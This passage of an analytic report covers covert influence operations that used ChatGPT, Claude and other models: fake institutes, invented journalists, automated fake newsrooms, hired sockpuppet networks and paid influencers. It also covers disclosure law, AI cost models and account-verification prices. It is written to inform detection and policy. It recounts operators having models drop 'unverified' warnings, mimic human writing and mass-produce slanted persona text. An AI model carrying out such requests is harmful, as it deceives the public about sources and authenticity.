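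In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Readers of the finished article would then have had no sign that any of its claims had been flagged.

### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute (IBI). The institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives a street address in Israel. Its website dates from February 2025, and by July 2026 it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

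OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts. The institute had copied 34 of them from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes changing the author. Yunas Samad of Bradford University had written one, on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, for Cambridge University Press, but the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham. It attributed a paper by three Migration Policy Institute researchers to an Australian professor of food science and added the professor's photograph. One of the researchers has a name similar to the professor's, so the error may have come from a careless search rather than been deliberate.

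Copying has an advantage over generating text because real scholars had written the articles, so a visitor who read one would find competent work. OpenAI thinks the operators used the copied articles to make the site look legitimate.

The institute's own contribution was a "sovereignty index", which it used in reports that favoured Russia and criticised Western countries. An index presents an opinion as a number, and few readers ask how the compilers arrived at it. Even a high score could be used to criticise a country. One report said Donald Trump had arrived in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world, then argued that the United States had voluntarily given up some of its autonomy.

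ChatGPT had a small part in this. Users generated posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to real Substack writers that usually asked them to follow the institute. One user also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), and another made logos for a dozen such channels. OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles or index reports. Some of the articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One refers to Germany's "traffic light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

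Some coverage attributed more of the work to ChatGPT. According to the subtitle of Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index. Brandt also reports that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it, and that UNICEF denied being its partner. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

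The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute strongly rejects the accusation that it is a fake Israeli think tank with links to foreign information operations, and says it chose Tel Aviv deliberately. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not establish how they, the institute and the Russian users were connected. The evidence that people in Russia covertly promoted the institute is therefore stronger than the evidence about who controls it, though the copied papers seriously discredit the institute regardless of who does.

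### Dark Clark

OpenAI reported a second front organization on 8 October 2026, and this one employed real researchers. The Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operators seem to have controlled it through an invented person named "Mia Clark", which is why OpenAI called the operation Dark Clark. Much of the operation was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some was meant to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

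The center's Latin American employees interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI concluded that they "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the center published seems to have been their own research. Unwitting staff make better cover than a persona because they have real careers, can meet people, and can't reveal an operation they don't know about. The center's focus on a subject so far from the war in Ukraine probably helped as well.

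In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says they also used it for translation and editing. In the more serious exceptions, the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of the resulting claims spread far enough to need official denials.

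In May 2026, by their own account, they also emailed schools in Peru from an address made to look like a regional education authority's. They persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. By then the story involved a real school and a real politician, so readers had little reason to suspect that it had started with a fake email.

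OpenAI found that the operators also took credit in their reports for events they had not caused. *Extra* confirms that the school event happened but not who arranged it.

OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that others have described as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked the same organisation to a Claude user in the Central African Republic who was producing material for a radio station there. The station's staff probably knew of its ties to Russia, because the employment contracts that Claude drafted for them required loyalty to "Russia and its contingent".

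### Manuel Godsin and the seven journalists

Inventing a writer takes less work than inventing an institute. The byline "Dr Manuel Godsin" appeared on 53 online articles, many of them on African news websites. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and worked for the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies. OpenAI found no credible evidence that such a person existed.

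OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta and banned a ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in edits and feedback in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager. The articles generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, and OpenAI called the operation No Bell.

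AI did much more of the writing here than it did for the Burke Institute. The user generated long articles as well as social media posts, though OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote everything under Godsin's name. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Somebody deleted the dashes from one finished article, and a Ghanaian news site published the garbled result.

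The Iranian operation that OpenAI called Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes them as Western personas who published more after the US-Iran war began. They pitched long articles to small and medium-sized publications on international affairs, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

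Antoniuk reports that these operators used ChatGPT to improve articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew little response. OpenAI thought the operation looked like commercial work for a client, but could not identify the firm or the client.

### LKM's seventy newsrooms

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used no outside editors. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to one Claude account that it linked to the agency. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, each with its own X account and invented reporters. Together the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters on X helped promote them.

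This network's sites depended on text from Claude, which wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others that legitimate journalists had published. The prompts specified a fixed data format, exact character limits, and three or four links to other pages on the same site, so software could publish each article automatically and search engines would rank the site higher.

Besides using rewriting to hide the original story, the operators had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and add a political angle to stories that had none. They also moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic concluded that the agency's politics depended on who was paying. A regular reader of a single LKM site could perhaps work out its political line, as with a conventional propaganda outlet, but would never see the sister site arguing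 the reverse.

The most likely paying client is someone with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The network ran 318 articles about Congo, mostly supporting its government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but these articles made up less than 4 per cent of the total. The purpose of the rest is less clear. Some may have been written for other clients, and some may only have made the sites look like newspapers. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned any of the articles, and found no evidence that a government was directing the network.

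The operators' efficiency exposed the network. On 11 September 2025, several of its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had also registered the domains within a ten-week period and put the sites on shared infrastructure, which allowed investigators to tie them to one account.

### Familiar methods with less work

OpenAI said its two October cases closely resembled "complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". It compared the Social Research Center to a Russian operation from 2020 that had posed as an independent news outlet. Forged letters and front institutes were in use long before 2020. In these cases, AI mostly took over office work, such as polishing a draft in a foreign language, writing to an editor or preparing a weekly report for a manager.

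AI helped some of these operations more than others. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian employees behind Dark Clark were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught". He thought the Iranians got more from it because it gave them English that legitimate outlets were willing to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. That seems right, since an editor reads the prose before anything else. LKM had the largest gain in output.

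OpenAI can rule out only its own models as the source of the Burke Institute's reports, so another company's model could have written them. Recorded Future (2025) believes that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, generates its articles with modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that it runs on its own machines.

### How invented authors got past editors

The outlets have explained very little. The Middle East Monitor, a British publication, ran at least 21 articles by four of the seven invented journalists, according to NBC News. The publication has taken down the author pages but did not answer NPR's questions. The American site Daily Kos said one persona had posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The site forbids pretending to be someone else, but this rule does little if nobody checks. The posts were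 still up when NPR reported on them.

Elsewhere, the likely explanation is that small foreign affairs publications need articles and have few people to vet contributors. Clumsy English used to be a warning sign, and AI has removed it. Each published article also makes the next one easier to place. An editor who looked up Godsin after the first dozen articles would have found the kind of publication record editors hope to see in a contributor.

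A better check is to look for evidence the writer could not have planted. OpenAI searched Norway's national research register and the library of the university that had supposedly awarded Godsin's doctorate, and found nothing in either. The author photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site for lawyers. An editor could have done the library search in a few minutes. A missing record is a good reason to ask the author for a copy of the thesis, though it does not prove fraud.

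Journalists are harder to check than scholars because they need no degree and many work freelance. An editor can call a previous employer on a number found independently, or insist on a video call with the journalist. Video calls are weaker evidence than they used to be, because software can now swap faces in live video. OpenAI banned a user, probably in China, who had asked ChatGPT for help installing such software.

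The quickest way to check an institute is to write to the people it lists. A single reply from any of the CFR experts could have exposed the Burke Institute's claim about them, and a web search for a sentence from its articles would often have found the original. Facebook Pages that pose as newspapers can be even easier to check, because Facebook often shows where their managers are. One of the Trolling Stone Pages, "El Horizonte", gave an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. "Kenya Watchtower", from the No Bell network, was previously called "Farmtown5".

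These checks would have done little to expose the Social Research Center. Its researchers were real people and their work was largely original, so a plagiarism search or a call to an author would have found nothing wrong. To uncover the operation, an editor or interviewee would have had to ask who paid the researchers, and then insist on meeting Mia Clark.

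## Hidden payment: agencies for hire, paid influencers and disclosure law

At the Social Research Center, the operators hid only who employed the researchers. Many covert campaigns similarly hide a payment. A client pays an agency, which runs fake accounts or pays people who already have an audience, and nobody tells the audience about the payment. AI can do much of the work of running fake accounts, but it is much less useful to an agency that hires a well-known commentator, who already has a public identity and a following.

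### From the client to the account

More than one company may stand between the client and the posts. Leaked documents from 2022 describe a campaign to defend the Serbian president, Aleksandar Vučić, according to *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee*, BGNES's summary of an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Perception, an Israeli consultancy, planned the strategy and the messages. One of the two men behind it was also Vučić's consultant. A second Israeli firm, Koios, ran about 20 fake profiles, along with blogs and specialised news sites, to counter criticism of the client. Koios described itself on its website as a fraud prevention firm.

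An arrangement like this hides the payer at each step. The client has a contract with a consultant, which is normal for a politician, and never logs in to a fake account. The consultant writes the strategy but doesn't post anything. The firm that does the posting can buy its accounts from a supplier and connect through proxy servers in the target country. It can also use the same accounts for several clients, so the subject of the posts doesn't identify any one of them. After the job, it can delete everything, as BGNES reports of companies like Koios.

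A platform that investigates the accounts may well trace them to the firm that ran them. But the contract and payment records are held elsewhere, and the platform has no power to demand them. Investigators can therefore often name the agency behind a campaign without being able to prove who ordered it.

Agencies sold covert influence campaigns before language models were much use to them. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how undercover reporters recorded a group called Team Jorge offering disinformation campaigns, hacking and blackmail for multimillion-dollar fees. The reporters verified that the group could run campaigns through fake accounts, but its claim to have worked on dozens of presidential elections is a sales pitch and deserves more caution. CyberScoop describes an industry of such firms in Israel.

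Some agencies also teach clients to run operations themselves. *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola. The training included launching an influence operation under supervision.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) finds that influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries, and compares the result to a market. Accounts are also for sale. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan and probably stored until they looked established. Meta classed them as intended for scams, but influence operators also buy aged accounts.

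### Invented people and paid people

A fake persona misleads the audience about both who is speaking and who is paying, whereas an agency that secretly pays a real person hides only the payment. The audience may have followed that person for years, and the person may believe what they are saying. If they label the post as an advertisement and name the sponsor, nothing is hidden.

People hired for influence operations don't always know who is paying them. In 2025 Meta reported that Russian operators had used "unwitting" freelance social media managers. Freelancers can't disclose a client they don't know about, which is a problem for any law that relies on the speaker to disclose who is paying.

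### Stoic

In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta both announced that they had acted against Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Stoic's work is an early documented case of a hired agency using a language model in a covert campaign. Most of the campaign was about the war in Gaza and targeted readers in the United States, Canada and Israel. Its fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens.

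Stoic used OpenAI's models to write web articles and comments, and to invent personas from variables such as age, gender and location, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). The users also asked for personal information about people in Israel who had commented on the Histadrut, a trade union federation, but the models refused to supply it. Some accounts that had posted about Canada later switched to the United States, India or the Histadrut. It seems unlikely that one client would want both praise for an Israeli trade union and criticism of India's ruling party, so the firm may have been using the same accounts for several jobs.

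Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) explains that Meta's automated systems had already been disabling many of the accounts and that the operators kept replacing them, probably with accounts from commercial account farms. The operators also seem to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. About 500 accounts followed the Pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. Real users who noticed the comments often called them propaganda.

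Stoic used AI to create personas and produce plenty of text, but its staff ran the accounts carelessly. Several accounts used the same computer-generated face, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. One comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. OpenAI put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale and found little engagement beyond the network's own accounts.

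The identity of the client is less certain. According to CyberScoop, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign and committed at least $2 million to it. JNS reports that the newspaper relied on documents and four unnamed current and former ministry members. The ministry "categorically" denied any involvement, according to The CyberWire. If the reported sum is right, the campaign had very little effect for the money spent.

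Meta banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (November 2024) described another network that spread a similar message and whose links were still unknown.

### The accounts that took Nvidia's side

On 10 November 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, published *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* in its outlet Model Republic. The article documents more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025. The accounts posted mostly about US export controls, the rules on which AI chips American companies may sell to China, and generally sided with the chipmaker Nvidia.

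The accounts concentrated on people who wanted tighter controls. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. They also insulted members of Congress from both parties. One account sent the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

Similar wording is part of the evidence for coordination. In early November, dozens of accounts defended Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, after the Financial Times reported on US intelligence suspicions about him and an alleged Chinese spy. Six of the accounts said in nearly the same words that Huang had already ruled out sending Nvidia's newest chips to China.

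X lists about 80 per cent of the accounts as based in the United States but warns that nearly all of these locations may be wrong, which suggests that those accounts connect through a proxy or similar service. The personas include day traders, a nurse's aide and an artist who draws in pencil.

Hundreds of pro-Nvidia accounts repeat one another's arguments and hide their location. Real supporters might do either, but so many accounts doing both is harder to explain. The strongest sign of a hired network is that the same accounts also promote unrelated causes, including the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's civil war. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation, apparently Koios, that claims to have gone out of business.

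None of this establishes who paid. A spokesperson for Nvidia told The Midas Project that the company had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried but so far failed to find their source. Nvidia would benefit from looser controls, but so would its suppliers, its investors and buyers in China. An interest in looser controls is a reason to investigate a possible client, but it doesn't show that the client paid.

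The posts also don't show whether AI was involved. A language model could easily have varied the wording of the six defences of Huang, so their similarity looks more like people copying from a script. People would have little need for a model to write replies such as "Peabrains".

### Tenet Media

In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, over a scheme that used real American commentators. According to the indictment, RT sent nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies to a media company in Tennessee, which journalists identified as Tenet Media. The company's nearly 2,000 videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube.

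The commentators already had large audiences, and at least one had a contract worth $400,000 a month. Prosecutors say the company's founders knew the money was Russian but told two of the commentators that it came from Eduard Grigoriann, a wealthy European banker who did not exist. So viewers didn't know about the Russian money, and apparently neither did those two commentators. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, several of whom called themselves victims.

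The Russians still tried to influence the coverage. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked the company to blame Ukraine and the United States, although Islamic State had claimed responsibility. One of the founders replied that a commentator was happy to cover it. Most of the videos were about divisive American subjects such as immigration and inflation, which the commentators would probably have discussed anyway. It is therefore hard to say what RT got for its money beyond a few favours and more of the commentators' usual content.

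AI had no evident part in the scheme. RT had access to bot software that could cheaply create fake American personas, but prosecutors say it spent millions on real Americans. It probably paid them because they already had audiences.

### Urban Legend and payment by the click

A week after the sockpuppet investigation, The Midas Project published a second one, about real people. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers on X probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The campaigns seem to have gone through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company used mainly by the American right. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI, with some promoting Nvidia's chip sales to China and others attacking Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

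The evidence comes from the shortened links that influencers posted. These links passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. That address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, so that somebody could count the clicks. Many of the final addresses named Urban Legend as the source of the visitor. An old version of Urban Legend's terms promised influencers a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of these links also invited followers to join the scheme, with a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

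This is good evidence of a payment system, although Model Republic says only that the influencers were "likely" paid, because a tracking link doesn't prove payment. It is less clear who the clients were. Most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns had links to a group associated with David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump. A campaign that helps Nvidia doesn't prove that Nvidia paid for it, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

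The influencers had 14 million followers, according to *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026). The posts could not easily have reached more people than that, and fewer must have read them.

Somebody may have paid for the articles too. One of the sites, Trending Politics, had categorized four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Another, Lyceum, opened in June 2026, and every policy editorial it ran without a byline in its first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign. Model Republic reports that the other editorials from the same account were rated largely AI-generated. AI may therefore have helped fill Lyceum's site, but the influencers' role didn't depend on it.

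An earlier warning came in January, when Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, pointed out suspicious similarities between posts in which more than a dozen conservative influencers opposed a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### What the law requires

US and EU law generally allows paid political persuasion but sometimes requires disclosure. The main legal rules divide the duty to disclose in different ways. AI companies' usage rules don't depend on any of them.

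| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | People who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client | Register with the Justice Department, report contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guides on endorsements | Advertisers, their agencies and paid endorsers | Disclose payment or any other connection that the audience would not expect |
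| FTC rule on fake reviews | Businesses and sellers of fake reviews or followers | Refrain from a list of deceptive practices |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Sponsors, agencies and publishers of political advertisements | Label the advertisement and disclose who paid, how much, and which vote or law it concerns |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | AI providers, and people who use AI professionally | Mark or disclose certain AI-generated material |

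FARA, passed in 1938, is the law that applies most directly to the Tenet Media case. Prosecutors accused the two RT employees of conspiring to violate it and to launder money. The duty to register would fall on the company and on anyone there who knowingly worked for RT. A commentator who believed the European banker was real would not have committed a crime under the act, because a conviction requires a wilful violation.

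FARA is harder to apply to Stoic, even if the Israeli ministry was the client, because the act covers agents who work within the United States and Stoic's staff were apparently in Israel. In 2018 prosecutors avoided a similar difficulty by charging staff of the Internet Research Agency with conspiring to obstruct the government bodies that enforce disclosure. Whether FARA applies to the accounts that took Nvidia's side depends on who the client was, which is unknown. An American company isn't a foreign client under FARA, even if it hires an agency abroad, and the clients suspected in the Urban Legend campaigns are American.

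The US government has also narrowed its enforcement. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only over conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", and told the Justice Department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. She disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force the same day. Agencies still have the same duty to register, but they have less reason to fear criminal charges if they ignore it. It is doubtful whether prosecutors would bring the Tenet case under this policy.

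The FTC's guides on endorsements apply whether the sponsor is foreign or American. If a company pays an influencer to praise its graphics card, both must make sure the audience can easily see the connection. The guides interpret a general ban on deceptive commercial practices, but they define a "product" broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, so a paid post praising Nvidia is arguably an endorsement. A paid post telling Congress to allow chip exports looks much more like political speech, which the commission has little power to regulate. Most of the Urban Legend posts about AI policy and much of what Tenet broadcast probably fall outside the guides for this reason.

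Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones attributed to people who don't exist. It also bans buying or selling fake followers to exaggerate somebody's influence for a commercial purpose. Each violation can cost more than $50,000. The rule would apply to an agency that used sockpuppets to review Nvidia's products. It probably doesn't cover sockpuppets who argue about export controls, or Stoic's apparent purchase of followers for a political campaign.

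The EU has closed part of this gap. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Influencers must label such posts if they are paid for them, but unpaid personal opinions need no label. In the three months before an election, agencies and publishers may not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. If the Urban Legend campaigns had been about an EU law and aimed at Europeans, the regulation would have required labels that US law apparently doesn't.

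Stoic, Tenet and the accounts that took Nvidia's side mainly addressed people outside the EU. BlackCore is a more relevant case. The Citizen Lab recounts a Reuters report that linked the company to alleged campaigns around the French municipal elections of March 2026. If a client outside the EU paid for political messages to be placed there, the sale would have been illegal. The regulation would also apply to the advertisements that Meta says Doppelgänger, the Russian operation, aimed at Hungary before its election. An operator who is hiding their identity will not name the sponsor honestly, so the law is more useful against agencies and publishers with an address and a bank account in Europe. Meta and Google avoided the regulation's duties when they stopped selling political advertisements in the EU.

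Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI use, not of payment. Since 2 August 2026, people who use AI professionally have had to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. AI providers must also build machine-readable marks into what their systems generate. An agreement that the EU's Council and Parliament reached in May 2026 gave providers whose systems were already on the market in August until 2 December to add these marks.

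A reader who sees an Article 50 label learns that a machine wrote the text, but not who ordered it. Tenet's videos would have needed no label, because real people made them. Stoic's AI-written articles would need one if a firm published them for European readers today, though it is less clear whether a one-line comment from a fake student counts as informing the public. The LKM network of false newsrooms, run from France, published the articles that exposed it in 2025, before the duty began. A similar network would now have to label its articles unless a person reviewed them and someone took editorial responsibility. An invented reporter can't take that responsibility, so to avoid the label the agency would have to take it and admit that it ran the newsroom.

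## What AI changes in the cost of a campaign

A covert campaign spends money on writing posts, translating them for a foreign audience, obtaining accounts, getting the posts in front of people and managing everybody involved. AI has made writing and translation much cheaper. It does less to reduce spending on accounts, distribution and management, which may well cost more than the text.

Translation may be the more important saving, since a language model produces Argentine Spanish for roughly the same price as English. Someone who reads Spanish still has to check the result. Skipping this check saves a wage but risks publishing an error like the Burke Institute's "Svetofor coalition".

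A model can invent a persona's biography, but it can't supply the phone number a platform asks for at registration or the followers who largely determine how many people see a post. It helps somewhat with management by writing progress reports and translating orders. But according to OpenAI, the Chinese "cyber special operations" still needed hundreds of staff even though they ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own systems.

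A sales pitch from the Russian Rybar network suggests what else clients pay for. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that included running accounts on X and Telegram, a network of amplifiers, and paid articles in French-language media. The same user had it edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these pitches, so the figure is only an asking price. Even so, using AI to write the posts would not reduce the cost of agents and events.

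### Musser's cost model

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Georgetown University researcher Musser (2023) estimated the cost of writing short social media posts, leaving out the cost of accounts and distribution. The estimate relies on press reports about Russian troll farms, which suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and had a quota of 5 to 25 posts an hour. On these figures, a post written by a person costs 44 cents on average.

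If a model writes everything and nobody checks it, the text costs a small fraction of that. Musser thought most operators would want a person to approve each draft, perhaps after a light edit. He assumed this person would work 2 to 10 times as fast as a writer, a range taken from studies of programmers using AI because nobody had measured how much it speeds up propagandists. Generating a 40-token post cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. Tokens are the pieces of words by which AI companies charge.

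The condition for AI being cheaper follows from the number of drafts that the operator throws away. If half the drafts are usable, each finished post requires two drafts, and the operator pays to generate and review both. If a quarter are usable, it requires four. The cost of a finished post is therefore the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by the usable share. AI is cheaper than writing by hand when

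**usable share > (generation cost + review cost) / cost of writing by hand**

where all the costs are for a single post or draft. In the middle of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts, so each costs about 36.5 cents. A reviewer who works six times as fast costs 6.1 cents a draft, and generation costs about 1 cent. AI then pays once about 19 per cent of the drafts are usable.

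Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges and got a higher average threshold, 25 per cent, with most results between 12 and 51 per cent. Most of that spread comes from the speed of review. If reviewing is only twice as fast as writing, at least half the drafts have to be usable even if the language model is free. The price of the model hardly matters, since removing the 1 cent for generation only lowers the threshold in the example from 19 to 17 per cent.

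Musser estimated that a model producing usable text three times out of four would cut the cost of each post by about two-thirds. Over a campaign of 10 million tweets, that would save $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A campaign of this size is large but realistic for a state. Musser estimated that Twitter's public archive of removed networks contained more than 10 million tweets each from Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

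The calculation has weak points. Nearly all its labour figures are Russian, and it treats a good comment and a clumsy one as equal if both are usable. Musser also doubted that every propaganda office wants to save money, since a department whose standing depends on how many people it employs has little reason to replace them.

### A campaign of 180,000 comments

Since 2023, prices have fallen much more for cheap models than for the most powerful ones. Musser used a price of $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list put its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $10. An OpenAI rate card for enterprise customers lists GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, costs 60 cents outside peak hours, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches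 V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

Suppose an operator runs 100 personas that each post 20 comments a day, which is the quota in the instructions for Trolling Stone. Over 90 days they post 180,000 comments. The table uses the middle of Musser's ranges for wages and speed and assumes that three-quarters of the drafts are usable. Each request to the model, GPT-6.2 Sol, contains 500 tokens of instructions, enough for a short persona description and the post to be answered, and returns 40 tokens.

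| | Writing by hand | AI drafts with human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts to write or review | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| Hours of work | 12,000 | About 2,700 |
| Wages | $65,600 | $14,600 |
| Language model | None | $340 |
| Total | $65,600 | About $14,900 |

AI cuts the campaign's cost by more than three-quarters and reduces the staff from about 20 people to four or five. Nearly all of the remaining cost is wages, so the choice of model makes little difference to the total. The same text would cost about $1,300 from GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $24 from DeepSeek at the rates in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Models that reason before they answer use more tokens, but even 1,000 extra tokens per draft would add only $2,400 to the Sol bill.

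The result depends much more on the reviewers. If they work only twice as fast as writers, the cost rises to about $44,000 and the saving falls to a third. An operator can also use no reviewers and post all the output unchecked, as the single operator in Bangladesh more or less did with invented news. The text for the whole campaign then costs a few hundred dollars at most. A quarter of it would be unusable by the operator's own standard, which matters a good deal if the personas are supposed to pass for careful, consistent people, but hardly at all if the aim is to flood a thread.

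Bulk comments were already cheap before AI. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study which found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post. At that rate, 180,000 comments would have cost about €9,000, less than the reviewed AI version in the table. The comments were probably generic and came from accounts with no distinct persona. A client who only wanted volume therefore had little to gain from a language model. AI makes the greatest difference to clients who want comments that answer a particular post in the voice of a particular persona, which used to require a paid writer.

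### The price of an account

The operator in the example also needs 100 accounts. Most platforms text a verification code to a new user's phone. To get around this check, operators can buy the use of a number for a single verification from vendors who keep thousands of SIM cards or rent virtual numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The averages below are for the year to July 2025.

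| Country or platform | One verification | 100 verifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $102 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $89 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $10 |

Verifying an account is expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a verification rose by 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, but did not rise on Facebook or Instagram. This is probably because WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. The researchers take the rise as a sign of demand from influence operations, which seems plausible,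 but the index doesn't show who bought the verifications.

When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent with another, mainly because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. Even if an operator used the worse vendor and had to pay for every failed attempt, 100 American accounts would take about 480 attempts and cost roughly $125.

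Registering accounts for 100 long-lived personas costs little. The researchers argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation, but paying Japanese prices would add only about 3 per cent to the AI-assisted budget. Regulation would matter more to an operation that uses thousands of throwaway accounts. It would also have to cover most of the world, since an account registered where registration is cheap can post about elections elsewhere.

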